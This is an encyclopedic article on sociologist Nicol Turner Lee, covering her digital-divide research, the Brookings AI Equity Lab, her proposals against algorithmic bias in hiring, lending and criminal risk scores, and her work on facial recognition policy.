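# Nicol Turner Lee on algorithmic bias and equity in AI policy

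## Her career and her argument about digital exclusion

Nicol Turner Lee is an American sociologist who studies how race, income and place affect people's access to technology, and how automated systems treat them. She directs the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and wrote *Digitally Invisible: How the Internet Is Creating the New Underclass* (2024). She argues that artificial intelligence (AI) tends to reproduce existing discrimination and that civil rights law should govern it. She thinks people without good internet access are the most exposed to this discrimination.

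Some terms from law and AI policy recur in the debates Turner Lee takes part in. Algorithmic bias means that an automated system produces systematically worse outcomes for one group, without a relevant difference that justifies them. A protected class is a group that US law shields from discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms a protected class without sufficient justification. Frontier risk is the danger of severe, large-scale harm from the most capable AI models, including loss of human control. Turner Lee came to these debates from an older subject, the digital divide, which is the gap between people who have usable, affordable internet access and people who do not.

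### From a Chicago computer lab to Brookings

Turner Lee graduated from Colgate University in 1990 and earned a master's degree and a doctorate in sociology at Northwestern University. As a graduate student she ran a computer lab in an affordable-housing complex in Chicago, where she tutored children and helped their parents look for jobs and public benefits. That work persuaded her that technology would soon drive inequality, she said in Colgate University's *Innovator fixes her sights on the "digitally invisible"* (2021). In 2009 the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, an African American think tank in Washington, offered her a post. Two former chairmen of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the Democrat William Kennard and the Republican Michael Powell, urged her to accept.

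She became the first director of the Joint Center's Media and Technology Institute, where she developed what her Brookings profile calls the first national study of minority broadband adoption. She wrote it with Jon Gant and Joseph Miller, and the Joint Center published it in March 2010, according to a citation in a Senate Commerce Committee document. The FCC then cited the study in its National Broadband Plan, which Congress had ordered. Turner Lee next became vice president and chief research and policy officer at the Multicultural Media, Telecom and Internet Council, then moved to Brookings, which chose her in 2020 to direct its technology center.

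Her standing in Washington comes more from this long record in telecommunications policy than from technical work in AI. Powell and Larry Irving, the former Commerce Department official she credits with coining "digital divide", both endorsed her book. In 2022, the American Sociological Association gave her its award for a distinguished career in the practice of sociology. She has also testified before Congress on AI and served on a National Academies committee on facial recognition.

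It is unclear which government roles she still holds. Her Brookings profile lists seats on a technology committee of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an AI safety board at the Department of Homeland Security and a State Department advisory committee. It also lists her as vice chair of the FCC's diversity council. But her witness biography from September 2025, U.S. Congress' *Nicol Turner Lee, Ph.D.*, mentions only that she "has participated" on federal boards, and names none. The profile may therefore include roles she no longer holds.

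### What "digitally invisible" means

Turner Lee started the book around the end of 2017 and did the fieldwork between 2018 and 2020 in the cities of Phoenix, Cleveland, Hartford and Syracuse; the smaller communities of Staunton, Virginia, and Marion, Alabama; and Garrett County, Maryland. In *The realities of being digitally invisible in the 21st century*, Turner Lee (2024) defines the digitally invisible as people "trapped by their own demography, geography, and circumstances" in an offline world while the rest of society moves online. She also uses the word "invisible" to criticize policymakers, who in her account have not seen what these people need.

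Turner Lee argues that employers, schools, clinics and public agencies now assume that everyone has an internet connection, so a person without one loses much more than entertainment. Because income, race and location already affect who can get a good connection, the move online adds a new disadvantage to old ones. She told Madelyn Lazorchak of the housing organization NeighborWorks in 2021 that weak competition among providers inflates prices in cities, while difficult terrain combines with low incomes in rural areas. Her account of the resulting "new underclass" departs from the usual picture of the divide by including older people and small farmers as well as many Black, Latino and Indigenous Americans.

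The people she interviewed show how exclusion happens. Joseph, a day laborer in Staunton, depended on a phone with a capped data plan to hear about work. When he hit the cap, he checked for messages over Wi-Fi at his girlfriend's mother's home, as Turner Lee recounted in Marketplace's *With the internet now a necessity, the digital underclass is still in need* (2024). After she first wrote about him, a reader offered to buy him a laptop. When she went back to his house, his mother told her he still had no access. Jon, whose family had farmed for four generations, could not compete with high-tech farms because good connectivity stopped at the edge of his property.

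Turner Lee met a woman named Francis in a Phoenix library. The librarians had told Francis to renew her card online, but she had no internet connection of her own and had to wait for her son's phone. Her doctor had reached her on that same phone to tell her she had advanced cancer, which allowed her to start treatment at once.

### Marion, Alabama

Marion, a small town in rural Perry County, is the most fully documented of the seven places. Turner Lee visited its public school, Francis Marion School, in August 2019 and described it in Brookings' *Bridging digital divides between schools and communities*. The school had about 700 pupils, nearly all of them Black and more than 70% economically disadvantaged. Only 39.8% of households in the county had an internet connection, according to Census Bureau data for 2013 to 2017.

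In 2016 the school received 700 iPads from Apple through ConnectED, an Obama administration program that enlisted companies to equip schools. The principal, Cathy Trimble, let pupils take the iPads home despite warnings that the pupils would sell or lose them. She said perhaps two or three went missing in one year. The iPads had no data service at first, so children sat on the ground outside the school to do homework over its Wi-Fi. Trimble then arranged a bundled AT&T connection for the school year. The school also opened a computer lab where parents could apply for jobs.

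Little had changed outside the school. Pupils returned their iPads every summer. The public library was two to three miles from the school, too far for many children without a ride, and it was closed the day Turner Lee came. A new ice cream parlor offered free Wi-Fi, but its owner said it sometimes drew more white customers than Black pupils because the pupils had no transportation. One mother credited the iPad with her son's better grades and had learned to apply for jobs online. She was about to leave town for a job in Selma.

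Turner Lee's later account of Marion is bleaker. She wrote in her 2024 summary of the book that the tablets became "books without paper" once the pandemic closed the school, because pupils had no broadband at home or nearby. She does not explain there what had happened to the AT&T service, but Apple's formal partnership with the school ended in the summer of 2019, which may partly explain it. Either way, the pupils' access depended on a temporary program and a determined principal.

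### What she proposes

Turner Lee's remedies aim to make access permanent. "Why America Needs a Tech New Deal," her 2021 essay in the journal *Democracy*, starts with the Universal Service Fund, an FCC subsidy that telephone and internet carriers pay for through a fee they can pass on to customers. She objects that the fund spends mainly on rural gaps and neglects cities where residents have little choice of provider. She wants it to support affordable service wherever people live, by cable, wireless or satellite.

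Lifeline, the fund's discount for low-income customers, would be open to more kinds of provider, and housing, food aid and veterans' agencies would offer it to the people they already serve. E-Rate, the part of the fund that connects schools and libraries, would also pay for pupils' home internet and for portable hotspots they could borrow. She calls the goal "No Child Left Offline". The essay cites an estimate by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, that 15 to 16 million schoolchildren lacked either home internet or a suitable device during the pandemic. It also calls for broadband apprenticeships and a paid national service corps for digital projects.

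At a 2024 event on the book, she went further and called for "radical responses", including subsidies in other areas such as housing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Analyst Calls for Connecting Digital Underclass* (2024).

### Is access the real problem?

A household can be offline because no company serves it, the price is too high, nobody there knows how to use the service, or nobody there wants it. Each cause calls for a different policy, and new cables solve only the first. Researchers increasingly treat the digital divide as several problems. Ali (2024), reviewing the *Handbook of Digital Inequality*, calls it "multiple and dynamic" and treats access as only one aspect of it.

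Turner Lee's fieldwork supports that view. Phoenix is among the best-connected cities in Arizona, yet only 79.6% of households in the school district she studied there had a broadband subscription. Francis, who was out of work, could not afford even the local cable company's low-cost plan. In Marion, Trimble had to start by showing some people how to turn on a tablet. Turner Lee accepts the point about skills, and told Oliver Wyman Forum's *The Unfinished Work of Closing the Digital Divide* that spending on networks would achieve little without spending on education. She has less to offer on lack of interest. In her 2020 paper, she acknowledges that some of the Americans who remain offline do not care for the technology, and her main answer is that children can win their parents over.

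The best national evidence on price comes from the Affordable Connectivity Program, a Biden-era discount on monthly internet bills that enrolled more than 20 million participants. Because these people could already buy service where they lived, the enrollment shows how widespread the burden of cost was. It does not show how many would otherwise have gone without the internet, since some had surely been paying full price before. The program has since ended, which Turner Lee blames on partisanship. The FCC also began to subsidize Wi-Fi on school buses and hotspots that libraries could lend, one of her smaller proposals, but it had scrapped the subsidy by October 2025. Both cases support her complaint that federal help comes and goes.

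Her claim that access changes lives has weaker support. At Francis Marion, three years after the iPads arrived, 23% of pupils were proficient in reading and 19% in math, and the school was on the state's list of failing schools. Trimble reported that every graduate of the previous year had gone to college, although the state rated only about half of graduates ready for it. Turner Lee cites a Federal Reserve study in which teenagers with a computer at home were 6 to 8 percentage points more likely to finish high school. She also cites a 2019 Reboot Foundation report that found lower test scores among fourth graders who used tablets in most or all of their classes. She concludes that technology alone cannot undo structural discrimination, and suggests that states measure pupils' engagement as well as their scores. That suggestion is reasonable, but her evidence of engagement comes from interviews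 and observation at two schools, with no similar school for comparison. Both schools had won a competitive grant.

A short *Library Journal* review praises *Digitally Invisible* as a "thorough narrative" that rethinks the divide through race and place. A longer essay, *Digitally Invisible Book Review* (2024), also admires the book but points out that Turner Lee did her main research before the pandemic and included few stories from Indigenous, Asian American or Pacific Islander communities, a gap she acknowledges. Brookings receives unrestricted support from Apple, AT&T, Comcast, Google, Microsoft and Verizon, several of which sell the services that a larger subsidy would pay for. It discloses this in the Marion paper and states that donations do not influence its findings.

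### The risks of being online

Another objection is that Turner Lee's goal of universal access could itself harm the people she wants to help, if she is right about algorithmic bias. Newly connected households hand over personal data, and the companies and agencies that collect it may use it for surveillance or feed it into biased systems.

She came closest to a reply in an October 2024 conversation about elections, Brookings' *How do artificial intelligence and disinformation impact elections?* (2024). She called technology a "two-sided coin" and said there will always be a tradeoff. The platforms that carry disinformation also let young Black activists find one another and helped isolated teenagers through the pandemic. She wanted people to examine each system in the setting where it would operate, and then decide whether to improve it or do without it. She did not want to ban the technology.

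This leaves open who decides, and by what standard. She has since set at least one firm limit, arguing with Sorelle Friedler in a November 2025 op-ed that generative AI needs to be banned in schools. But she could give a stronger answer, which is that staying offline offers little protection because police departments, hospitals and employers can run their algorithms on people who have never had broadband. Someone without a connection may face the same automated decision and have a harder time finding out about it or appealing.

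### The AI Equity Lab and TechTank

Turner Lee launched the AI Equity Lab at Brookings in 2023 to work on those systems directly. In *The AI Equity Lab*, her slides for a presentation that December, Turner Lee (2023) describes a project that brings together people from different disciplines and sectors to find practical ways of making AI fairer. She says the Lab is meant to support "non-discriminatory, anti-racist, and anti-colonial" AI. Her co-chair is Renée Cummings of the University of Virginia.

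The Lab works one sector at a time. The original plan named health care, employment, education, housing, criminal justice, and voting and election security. For each, a workshop would bring experts together, some of them off the record, and a short brief would then describe the problem, likely harms, existing safeguards and possible new policies. A longer report combining the briefs was planned for spring 2024. According to Brookings' *Why an equity lens is critical in the design and deployment of AI*, by December 2024 the Lab had engaged more than 60 experts in areas that included education, health care, criminal justice and journalism, which was not in the original plan. The method yields informed judgment about policy but was not designed to measure how particular AI systems perform.

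Turner Lee also planned a "Hidden Figures" repository, a directory of experts whom policymakers and journalists tend to overlook. In her slides, she made the case for it by following a *New York Times* "who's who" of modern AI, published the day before her talk, with a slide on women of color in the field.

The Lab was still publishing in 2026. Brookings' *The AI Equity Lab* lists work by Eduardo Levy Yeyati (November 2025); Brooke Tanner, Josie Stewart and Turner Lee (December 2025); and Morgan Gray, Kennedy Satterfield, Traci Morris and Turner Lee (February 2026). A separate series, "AI safety and the global majority", invites experts from outside the West to challenge Western assumptions about which dangers matter.

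The same page collects episodes on AI equity from *The TechTank Podcast*, which the technology center publishes every two weeks. Turner Lee and her Brookings colleague Darrell West host the podcast and interview researchers and policymakers about technology policy, including AI. In August 2024, West interviewed her about *Digitally Invisible* and what a Harris presidency might do for the people the book describes.

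## How algorithms come to discriminate, and her remedies

Turner Lee gave her fullest account of algorithmic bias in *Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation*, a paper she wrote for Brookings in 2019 with Paul Resnick of the University of Michigan and Genie Barton of the Better Business Bureau. They drew on two roundtables with 40 participants, mostly from universities, technology companies and advocacy groups. They define an algorithm as biased if it produces worse outcomes for some people than for others and no relevant difference between them justifies this, even if nobody intended it. This definition leaves room for argument, because a lender accused of bias can reply that a difference between applicants, such as income, is relevant.

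### The cases

Amazon built a hiring program from ten years of résumés, most of them from white men. The program marked down any résumé that contained the word "women's" or came from a graduate of a women's college. Amazon removed those terms but could not rule out that the program would favor men in other ways, so it abandoned the project. The Harvard researcher Latanya Sweeney found that online searches for African American names were more likely to bring up ads for arrest records.

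The MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They were right 99% of the time for white men, but one misclassified more than 20% of darker-skinned women and the other two about 34%. IBM and Microsoft promised improvements.

The most disputed case is COMPAS, a risk score that judges use to help decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. The news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants were more likely to get high scores than white defendants who were equally likely to reoffend. Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure of fairness. It argued that Black and white defendants with the same high score reoffended at almost the same rate.

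### Where the bias comes from

Turner Lee and her co-authors concentrate on two causes, both in the training data (the past examples a program learns from). The first is historical prejudice. If police arrest Black Americans more often because of discrimination, a risk score based on arrest records will reflect that pattern. The program can then make its own data worse. For example, someone who clicks on an ad for an expensive credit card will see more such ads, and the system never collects data on whether she would have preferred a cheaper card.

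The second cause is unrepresentative data. By the estimate the authors cite, most collections of faces used for training were more than 75% male and more than 80% white, so the programs had few darker-skinned women to learn from.

One of their examples fits neither cause neatly. Amazon chose neighborhoods for same-day delivery by counting its Prime members, measuring the distance to a warehouse and checking that enough drivers would go there. Nothing suggests that this data was wrong or incomplete, but the choice excluded poor, mostly Black neighborhoods. The harm came from Amazon's goal, so better data would not have removed it.

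### How to look for it

A company can start by comparing results for different groups. If a job-matching program gives men higher average scores than women, the company should investigate. It can also run simulations before using the program on real applicants. Unequal results may have a fair explanation, so Turner Lee and her co-authors suggest also comparing error rates to see whether the program makes more mistakes about one group.

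Both comparisons require the company to know who belongs to which group. Leaving race and sex out of the data may not prevent discrimination, because a program can infer them from proxies, such as a ZIP code that closely tracks race. Leaving them out can also cause harm. In many places women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a risk score that ignores sex will overstate the danger women pose.

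### When fairness measures conflict

An example with invented numbers, which do not come from Turner Lee, shows how ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right. In the example, a score flags some people as likely to reoffend and does not flag the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Reoffenders the score flags | 300 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
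| All people the score flags | 500 | 300 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Non-reoffenders the score flags | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (about 17%) |

The score flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in either group. Yet among people who would never reoffend, those in Group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in Group B.

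This follows from the arithmetic. Let *p* be a group's reoffending rate, *c* the share of reoffenders the score catches, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders who get a false flag is then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*.

With *c* and *v* both at 60%, the last two factors multiply to 0.4 in each group. The first factor is 1 for Group A and 3/7 for Group B, so their false-flag rates are 40% and 17%. Flagging another 160 non-reoffenders in Group B would equalize the rates, but then only 39% of the people flagged there would reoffend, compared with 60% in Group A.

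Better data can reduce the errors, and may show that uneven policing distorted the measured rates. But as long as the groups' true rates differ, a score that wrongly flags anyone cannot equalize all three measures, so somebody has to choose among them. A defendant who would not reoffend has most reason to care about false flags, while a judge needs a score to mean the same thing for everyone.

Turner Lee and her co-authors accept that equalizing every error rate is generally impossible, citing a proof by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and write that "fairness is a human, not a mathematical, determination". They advise developers to look first for changes that narrow the gap between groups without making the program less accurate, such as adding data on poorly represented groups. They also report research on COMPAS that concluded that meeting common standards of fairness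 could mean releasing more high-risk defendants, making the public less safe.

For the hard cases, they call for principles to decide which errors to equalize in which situations, but they do not supply any. Turner Lee had not supplied any in *Detecting racial bias in algorithms and machine learning* (2018) either. She listed equal false-flag rates there as one of three approaches to fairness but did not choose among them.

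### Her remedies

Her legal proposal builds on that 2018 paper's distinction between explicit and implicit bias. Explicit bias occurs when people use data to single out a group. Facebook, for example, let advertisers exclude "ethnic affinity" groups from ads for housing, jobs and credit. Turner Lee thought the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 could already deal with this. Implicit bias enters data and design through attitudes that people do not know they hold. She put COMPAS in this category and argued that the same laws are poorly suited to it.

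The distinction is too sharp. Disparate impact is meant to cover harm that nobody intended, but she did not discuss it in 2018. The 2019 paper does, citing *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 Supreme Court case against an employer whose test and diploma requirements favored white applicants and had no connection to the work. She and her coauthors ask Congress to clarify how the three laws apply to online decisions, since most civil rights law predates the internet. They expect clearer rules to make developers more careful from the start.

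They also want Congress to relax some rules. One way is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a company may test a product under temporarily relaxed rules. Britain had run one for financial technology since 2014, and Arizona had become the first US state to create one. The authors would also consider a safe harbor, a legal promise not to penalize specified conduct, for companies that collect sensitive data, such as race, to find and correct bias. This is among their most practical ideas, because companies that avoid collecting such data for fear of penalties cannot compare results across groups.

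The best-known proposal is the bias impact statement, a set of questions that developers answer before and during use of an algorithm, to find out whom it may harm. The template in the Brookings paper includes these:

- "What will the automated decision do?"
- "How will potential bias be detected?"
- "What are the potential bad outcomes and how will we know?"
- "Is there a role for civil society organizations in the design of the algorithm?"

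Other questions are whether the training data are diverse and reliable enough, what threshold will trigger a correction, and whether the design team can foresee how the program will work in different cultures. The authors present all this as voluntary. They also propose regular audits, preferably by outsiders, and human involvement in decisions with serious consequences.

Turner Lee particularly emphasizes diverse design teams. In 2018 she reported that Black and Hispanic workers together made up less than 6% of programmers, software developers and similar staff. She argued that a more diverse team could have prevented the Google photo error that labeled two Black people as gorillas. That is plausible, but she supports it with examples rather than a comparison of diverse and uniform teams. A diverse team would still face the conflict between fairness measures.

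The last remedy is public understanding of algorithms, so that people can recognize biased decisions and respond to them. Such understanding helps most when the error is visible, as with a mislabeled photograph, but a rejected job applicant usually cannot see how the program scored anyone else.

### Lending, in 2019 and 2025

Turner Lee presented these proposals to the House Financial Services Committee's task force on AI on June 26, 2019. In her statement, *Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2019), she pointed out that 17% of African Americans and 14% of Hispanics had no bank account, compared with 3% of whites. In 2017, lenders turned down 19.3% of Black applicants for home loans and 7.9% of white applicants. These figures do not isolate discrimination, since they do not account for income or debt, and they are not specific to algorithms. She was concerned that programs trained on such a history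 would repeat it. She warned of "weblining", the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's term for sorting whole communities by credit risk.

Her advice in 2019 relied heavily on cooperation. She asked Congress to modernize civil rights law and to support regulatory sandboxes and safe harbors. She also suggested a "gold seal of approval" for companies with good practices.

She testified again on September 18, 2025, to the committee's subcommittee on digital assets, financial technology and AI. By then she was defending protections that already existed. In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, had told lenders that they must give accurate and specific reasons when an AI system leads them to refuse credit. In *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2025), she said the government had since revoked such measures and downsized the bureau. She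 asked Congress to fund enforcement and protect the agencies' independence, and looked to state attorneys general to act where the federal government did not.

She had also become warier of sandboxes. She cited the CFPB's conclusion that its own experiments had entrenched a single company's advantage, and she opposed "waivers" that let some firms avoid the rules. She argued that any sandbox should require disclosure and continuous monitoring, though she still favored using sandboxes to test ways of reducing bias.

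In her 2025 testimony, Turner Lee proposed a legal duty to tell consumers when an algorithm contributes to a decision that could harm them, even if a human makes the final choice. This proposal took the place of the bias impact statement, which does not appear in the testimony. She also asked firms to keep control of AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little direction. She still worried about biased data. Almost 50 million American adults had too little credit history for common scoring models, she said, and Black consumers were twice as likely as white ones to have no score or a poor one.

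### Newer evidence from hiring

Much of the evidence in the 2019 paper concerns older programs. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, tested language models on a task like the one Amazon had tried to automate. They used 554 real or realistic résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and put names strongly associated with Black women, Black men, white women and white men on the same résumés. Three models measured how closely each résumé matched each job. The researchers selected the top 10% and checked whether any group appeared significantly more often than expected by chance.

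Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for sex and 27 for race. The models favored men's names in 51.9% of the sex tests and women's in 11.1%, with no significant difference in the rest. They favored white-associated names in 85.1% of the race tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Black men did worst, as the models never favored their names in direct comparisons with white men's. These are percentages of tests, so the 85.1% figure is not a white applicant's chance of selection.

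The study supports Turner Lee's warning about proxies by showing that a name alone can change a ranking, but it does not measure how often employers' own systems discriminate. *TPL research on AI hiring bias sparks critical conversation* (2025), from the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, acknowledges that the three models were open ones not adapted for hiring. To mirror the US population, the study also used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black men's names, so some of the gap may reflect how rarely a name appeared in the models' training text.

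In a larger experiment, An and colleagues tested leading models on about 361,000 fictitious résumés. The models favored women but still put Black men at a disadvantage, according to VoxDev's *AI in hiring*. Both studies found a disadvantage for Black men, but which sex the models favor depends on the model and the test. Both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced their leading models.

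### Can companies police themselves?

A company that completes a bias impact statement chooses its own tests and threshold, and does not have to show anyone its answers. The AI Now Institute at New York University had already proposed a more public process for government agencies, with outside experts, notice to the people affected, a comment period, and support for people who challenge a decision. Turner Lee and her co-authors thought this process lacked forethought and oversight. But their own template only has companies consider how open to be with "internal partners, clients, and customers", who may not be the people the algorithm is used to judge.

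Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, which all appear in the paper's examples, donated to Brookings, and Resnick consulted for Facebook. The paper discloses these ties, but voluntary statements and relaxed rules would suit such companies.

The paper's own evidence supports outside checks. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, commissioned independent research on the results of an algorithm it used to help screen reports of child abuse. In 2017 researchers found that error rates differed by race, and the county was able to rebuild the tool because it owned the algorithm. Private employers have more room to avoid scrutiny. New York City has required audits of hiring algorithms since 2023, but Wilson and Caliskan point out that the law exempts firms that use AI alongside human decision-makers and lets firms judge whether they qualify. They add that human reviewers may simply trust the program, which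 weakens another of Turner Lee's safeguards.

Cazarín (2025) went further in criticizing sandboxes in *Sandbox or Quicksand*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform. He attacked a Senate bill that would let AI companies seek exemptions from federal oversight for up to ten years, and a House bill that would let banks seek exemptions for AI projects. He objected that the House bill did not mention fair lending law. The House bill's sponsors say it would balance innovation with consumer protection, according to the House Financial Services Committee.

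Cazarín quotes Turner Lee's 2025 testimony in support, and the two largely agree on exemptions. The objection succeeds against Turner Lee's 2019 proposals, which left too much to the companies' goodwill. Her later version answers much of it, since disclosure and monitoring would give outsiders something to check. She hasn't yet explained which rules her kind of sandbox would relax. If it would relax only the rules that discourage testing for bias, a safe harbor would achieve the same thing with less risk.

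### If federal agencies stop enforcing the law

A more serious weakness of her reliance on existing law is that much of the federal government has abandoned disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (law firm Cooley, *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*). The CFPB removed the doctrine from its fair lending rules effective July 21, 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*), and the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing it in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

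Federal agencies are also moving away from disparate impact liability in housing and employment. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate impact rules, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). HR Law Watch's *Disparate impact theory faces further federal scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has declared the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unlawful. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

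The administration argues that the doctrine pushes companies to make decisions by race in order to improve their statistics. Some companies may well do that, but a statistical gap alone does not make a practice unlawful. The law firm Baker Donelson's *Disparate impact liability is top of mind* explains that a lender can defend a practice that serves a legitimate business need if no less discriminatory alternative exists. The administration's argument also threatens Turner Lee's safe harbor, because a company that uses race to test a program and then adjusts the program could be accused of intentional discrimination.

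The statutes remain in force, and the courts decide what they mean. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted it for housing in 2015, so workers and tenants have a firm legal basis for private lawsuits. The law on credit is less settled. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn parts of the CFPB rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them. It was the second suit against the rule.

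States can act too. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rules, and in *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations*, the law firm Steptoe expects legal risk for lenders to shift to state enforcement and private suits. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with a student lender, partly over AI models that could disadvantage Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Turner Lee cited that case to Congress as an example to follow.

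These routes still allow her legal argument, but they protect fewer people. Rejected borrowers see only their own results, while the lender has the figures that would reveal a pattern. If federal examiners no longer look for such patterns, borrowers' protection may depend on whether their state's attorney general does.

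## Facial recognition, personal data and generative AI

Discrimination lawsuits usually come after the harm. Turner Lee also wants rules that apply earlier and limit who may use facial recognition, personal data and generative AI in schools, and for what purposes.

### From a wrong match to an arrest

A facial recognition program converts a photograph of a face into a template, a set of numbers describing its features, and then scores how similar two templates are. A phone compares its owner's face with a single stored image. Police usually have a harder task because they start with a picture of an unknown suspect and search a gallery of mugshots, driver's license photos or images from the internet.

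With a clear photograph, the best programs find the right entry in a government database of 12 million people 99.9% of the time, according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the report of a committee on which Turner Lee served. The danger of misidentification is greater when the suspect is not in the database. Every candidate the program returns is then the wrong person, as Patrick Grother of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests these programs, points out in *Face Recognition* (2026). Police can have the program report only faces that score above a threshold, but in investigations it typically returns a fixed number of candidates, however weak the matches.

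Even with a threshold, larger galleries offer more chances for error. If each comparison had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a search of 12 million photos would produce 12 false matches on average. Some programs adjust their scores to offset this.

In *Statement of Nicol Turner Lee* (2024), her testimony to the US Commission on Civil Rights, Turner Lee described how a facial recognition match led to the arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man from Farmington Hills. In 2020 Detroit police were looking for a man who had stolen five watches from a shop. They ran an image from the security footage through a facial recognition system, which returned Williams as one of several possible matches. A security contractor for the shop, who had not seen the theft, picked him out of six photographs. Officers arrested him on his front lawn in front of his wife and two young daughters and held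 him for 30 hours. A prosecutor later dropped the charges.

The photo lineup added almost no independent evidence, because the program had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the footage, and anyone comparing the faces could make the same mistake. Simple checks would have helped in other cases. Michael Oliver had tattoos that the suspect in the video clearly lacked. Nijeer Parks had a receipt from 30 miles away, but he spent at least ten days in a New Jersey jail and paid about $5,000 for his defense.

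Turner Lee counted six such arrests, all of Black people, and put most of the blame on police procedure. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented cases, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Most involved Black people, but police also jailed a white grandmother from Tennessee for nearly six months over bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. Nobody knows the true total, or what share of searches go wrong, because there is no comprehensive data on how often police use the technology.

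### Accuracy by race, sex and age

Turner Lee attributes the uneven accuracy of these programs partly to photography. From 1954 Kodak calibrated its film production with pictures of a white employee named Shirley, and darker faces came out badly. Turner Lee argues that cameras still handle dark skin poorly and that this contributes to false results.

This history explains missed matches better than false ones. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches mainly to similarity between faces and finds them even in excellent photographs, although Grother shows that very low resolution can cause them too. Turner Lee's other explanation, unrepresentative training data, fits the wrongful arrests better. Some Chinese programs have the lowest false-match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in training matters.

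In NIST results from March 2025, which the Federation of American Scientists summarizes, the ten best facial recognition programs still falsely matched West African faces about 23 times as often, on average, as Eastern European ones. They falsely matched women 4.6 times as often as men. For the top program, the false match rate ranged from about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

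These ratios are inexact. NIST uses country of birth as a rough proxy for race, it has less data on the narrowest groups, and mislabeled photographs may inflate some of the rates. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5. But NIST uses good portraits for this test, and images from security cameras are much harder to match. The gap in police work could therefore be larger, but researchers have no large collection of such images with known identities to measure it.

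In Brookings' *Police surveillance and facial recognition* (2022), Turner Lee and Caitlin Chin relied partly on Joy Buolamwini's research on programs that classify faces by sex, which is a different task from identifying a person. NIST's results support their point about policing more directly.

### Harm from accurate software

Turner Lee and Chin's main argument is that police could use even a program with near-perfect accuracy in ways that reproduce existing racial disparities. Officers are more likely to run searches on Black and Latino people. Turner Lee and Chin cite an NAACP figure that police are five times as likely to stop a Black person as a white one. Past arrests also make Black and Latino people's photographs more likely to be in the gallery, and a white offender with no arrest record may escape identification for the same offense.

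More accurate facial recognition could increase some harms. Baltimore police reportedly used the technology in 2015 to identify people protesting the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man who died after an arrest. A more accurate program would have identified more of them. In her testimony, Turner Lee also cited legal scholar Chaz Arnett's research on Baltimore's "StingRay" phone trackers, which were used in mostly non-white areas 90% of the time.

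This evidence shows where police direct surveillance, but it does not measure how much harm facial recognition adds. Police could also reply that people in heavily policed neighborhoods are often victims of crime and benefit when detectives solve it. That reply is persuasive for murder or robbery but much less so for protests and petty offenses.

### Between a ban and regulated use

Police have some evidence that the technology is useful. The New York Police Department made 2,878 arrests from facial recognition in its first five years of use, and police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But these totals do not show how many arrests led to convictions or how many cases detectives would have solved anyway.

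The National Academies committee included Grother and an official from the Washington, DC, police, and its sponsors were the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. It rejected an outright ban as impractical and politically implausible. Members agreed that the law should allow some uses, restrict others and probably prohibit a few, but they could not agree on which. For police investigations, the National Academies report calls for:

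- validated systems and trained operators;
- public disclosure of how police may use the technology;
- notice to people whom it helped to identify;
- limits that balance privacy against public safety.

The committee also asked NIST to continue its testing and urged the White House to consider an executive order on federal use of facial recognition. It proposed a risk management framework made up of questions about accuracy, privacy and redress, similar to Turner Lee's bias impact statement. It also proposed that police use facial recognition at protests only to identify people suspected of crimes.

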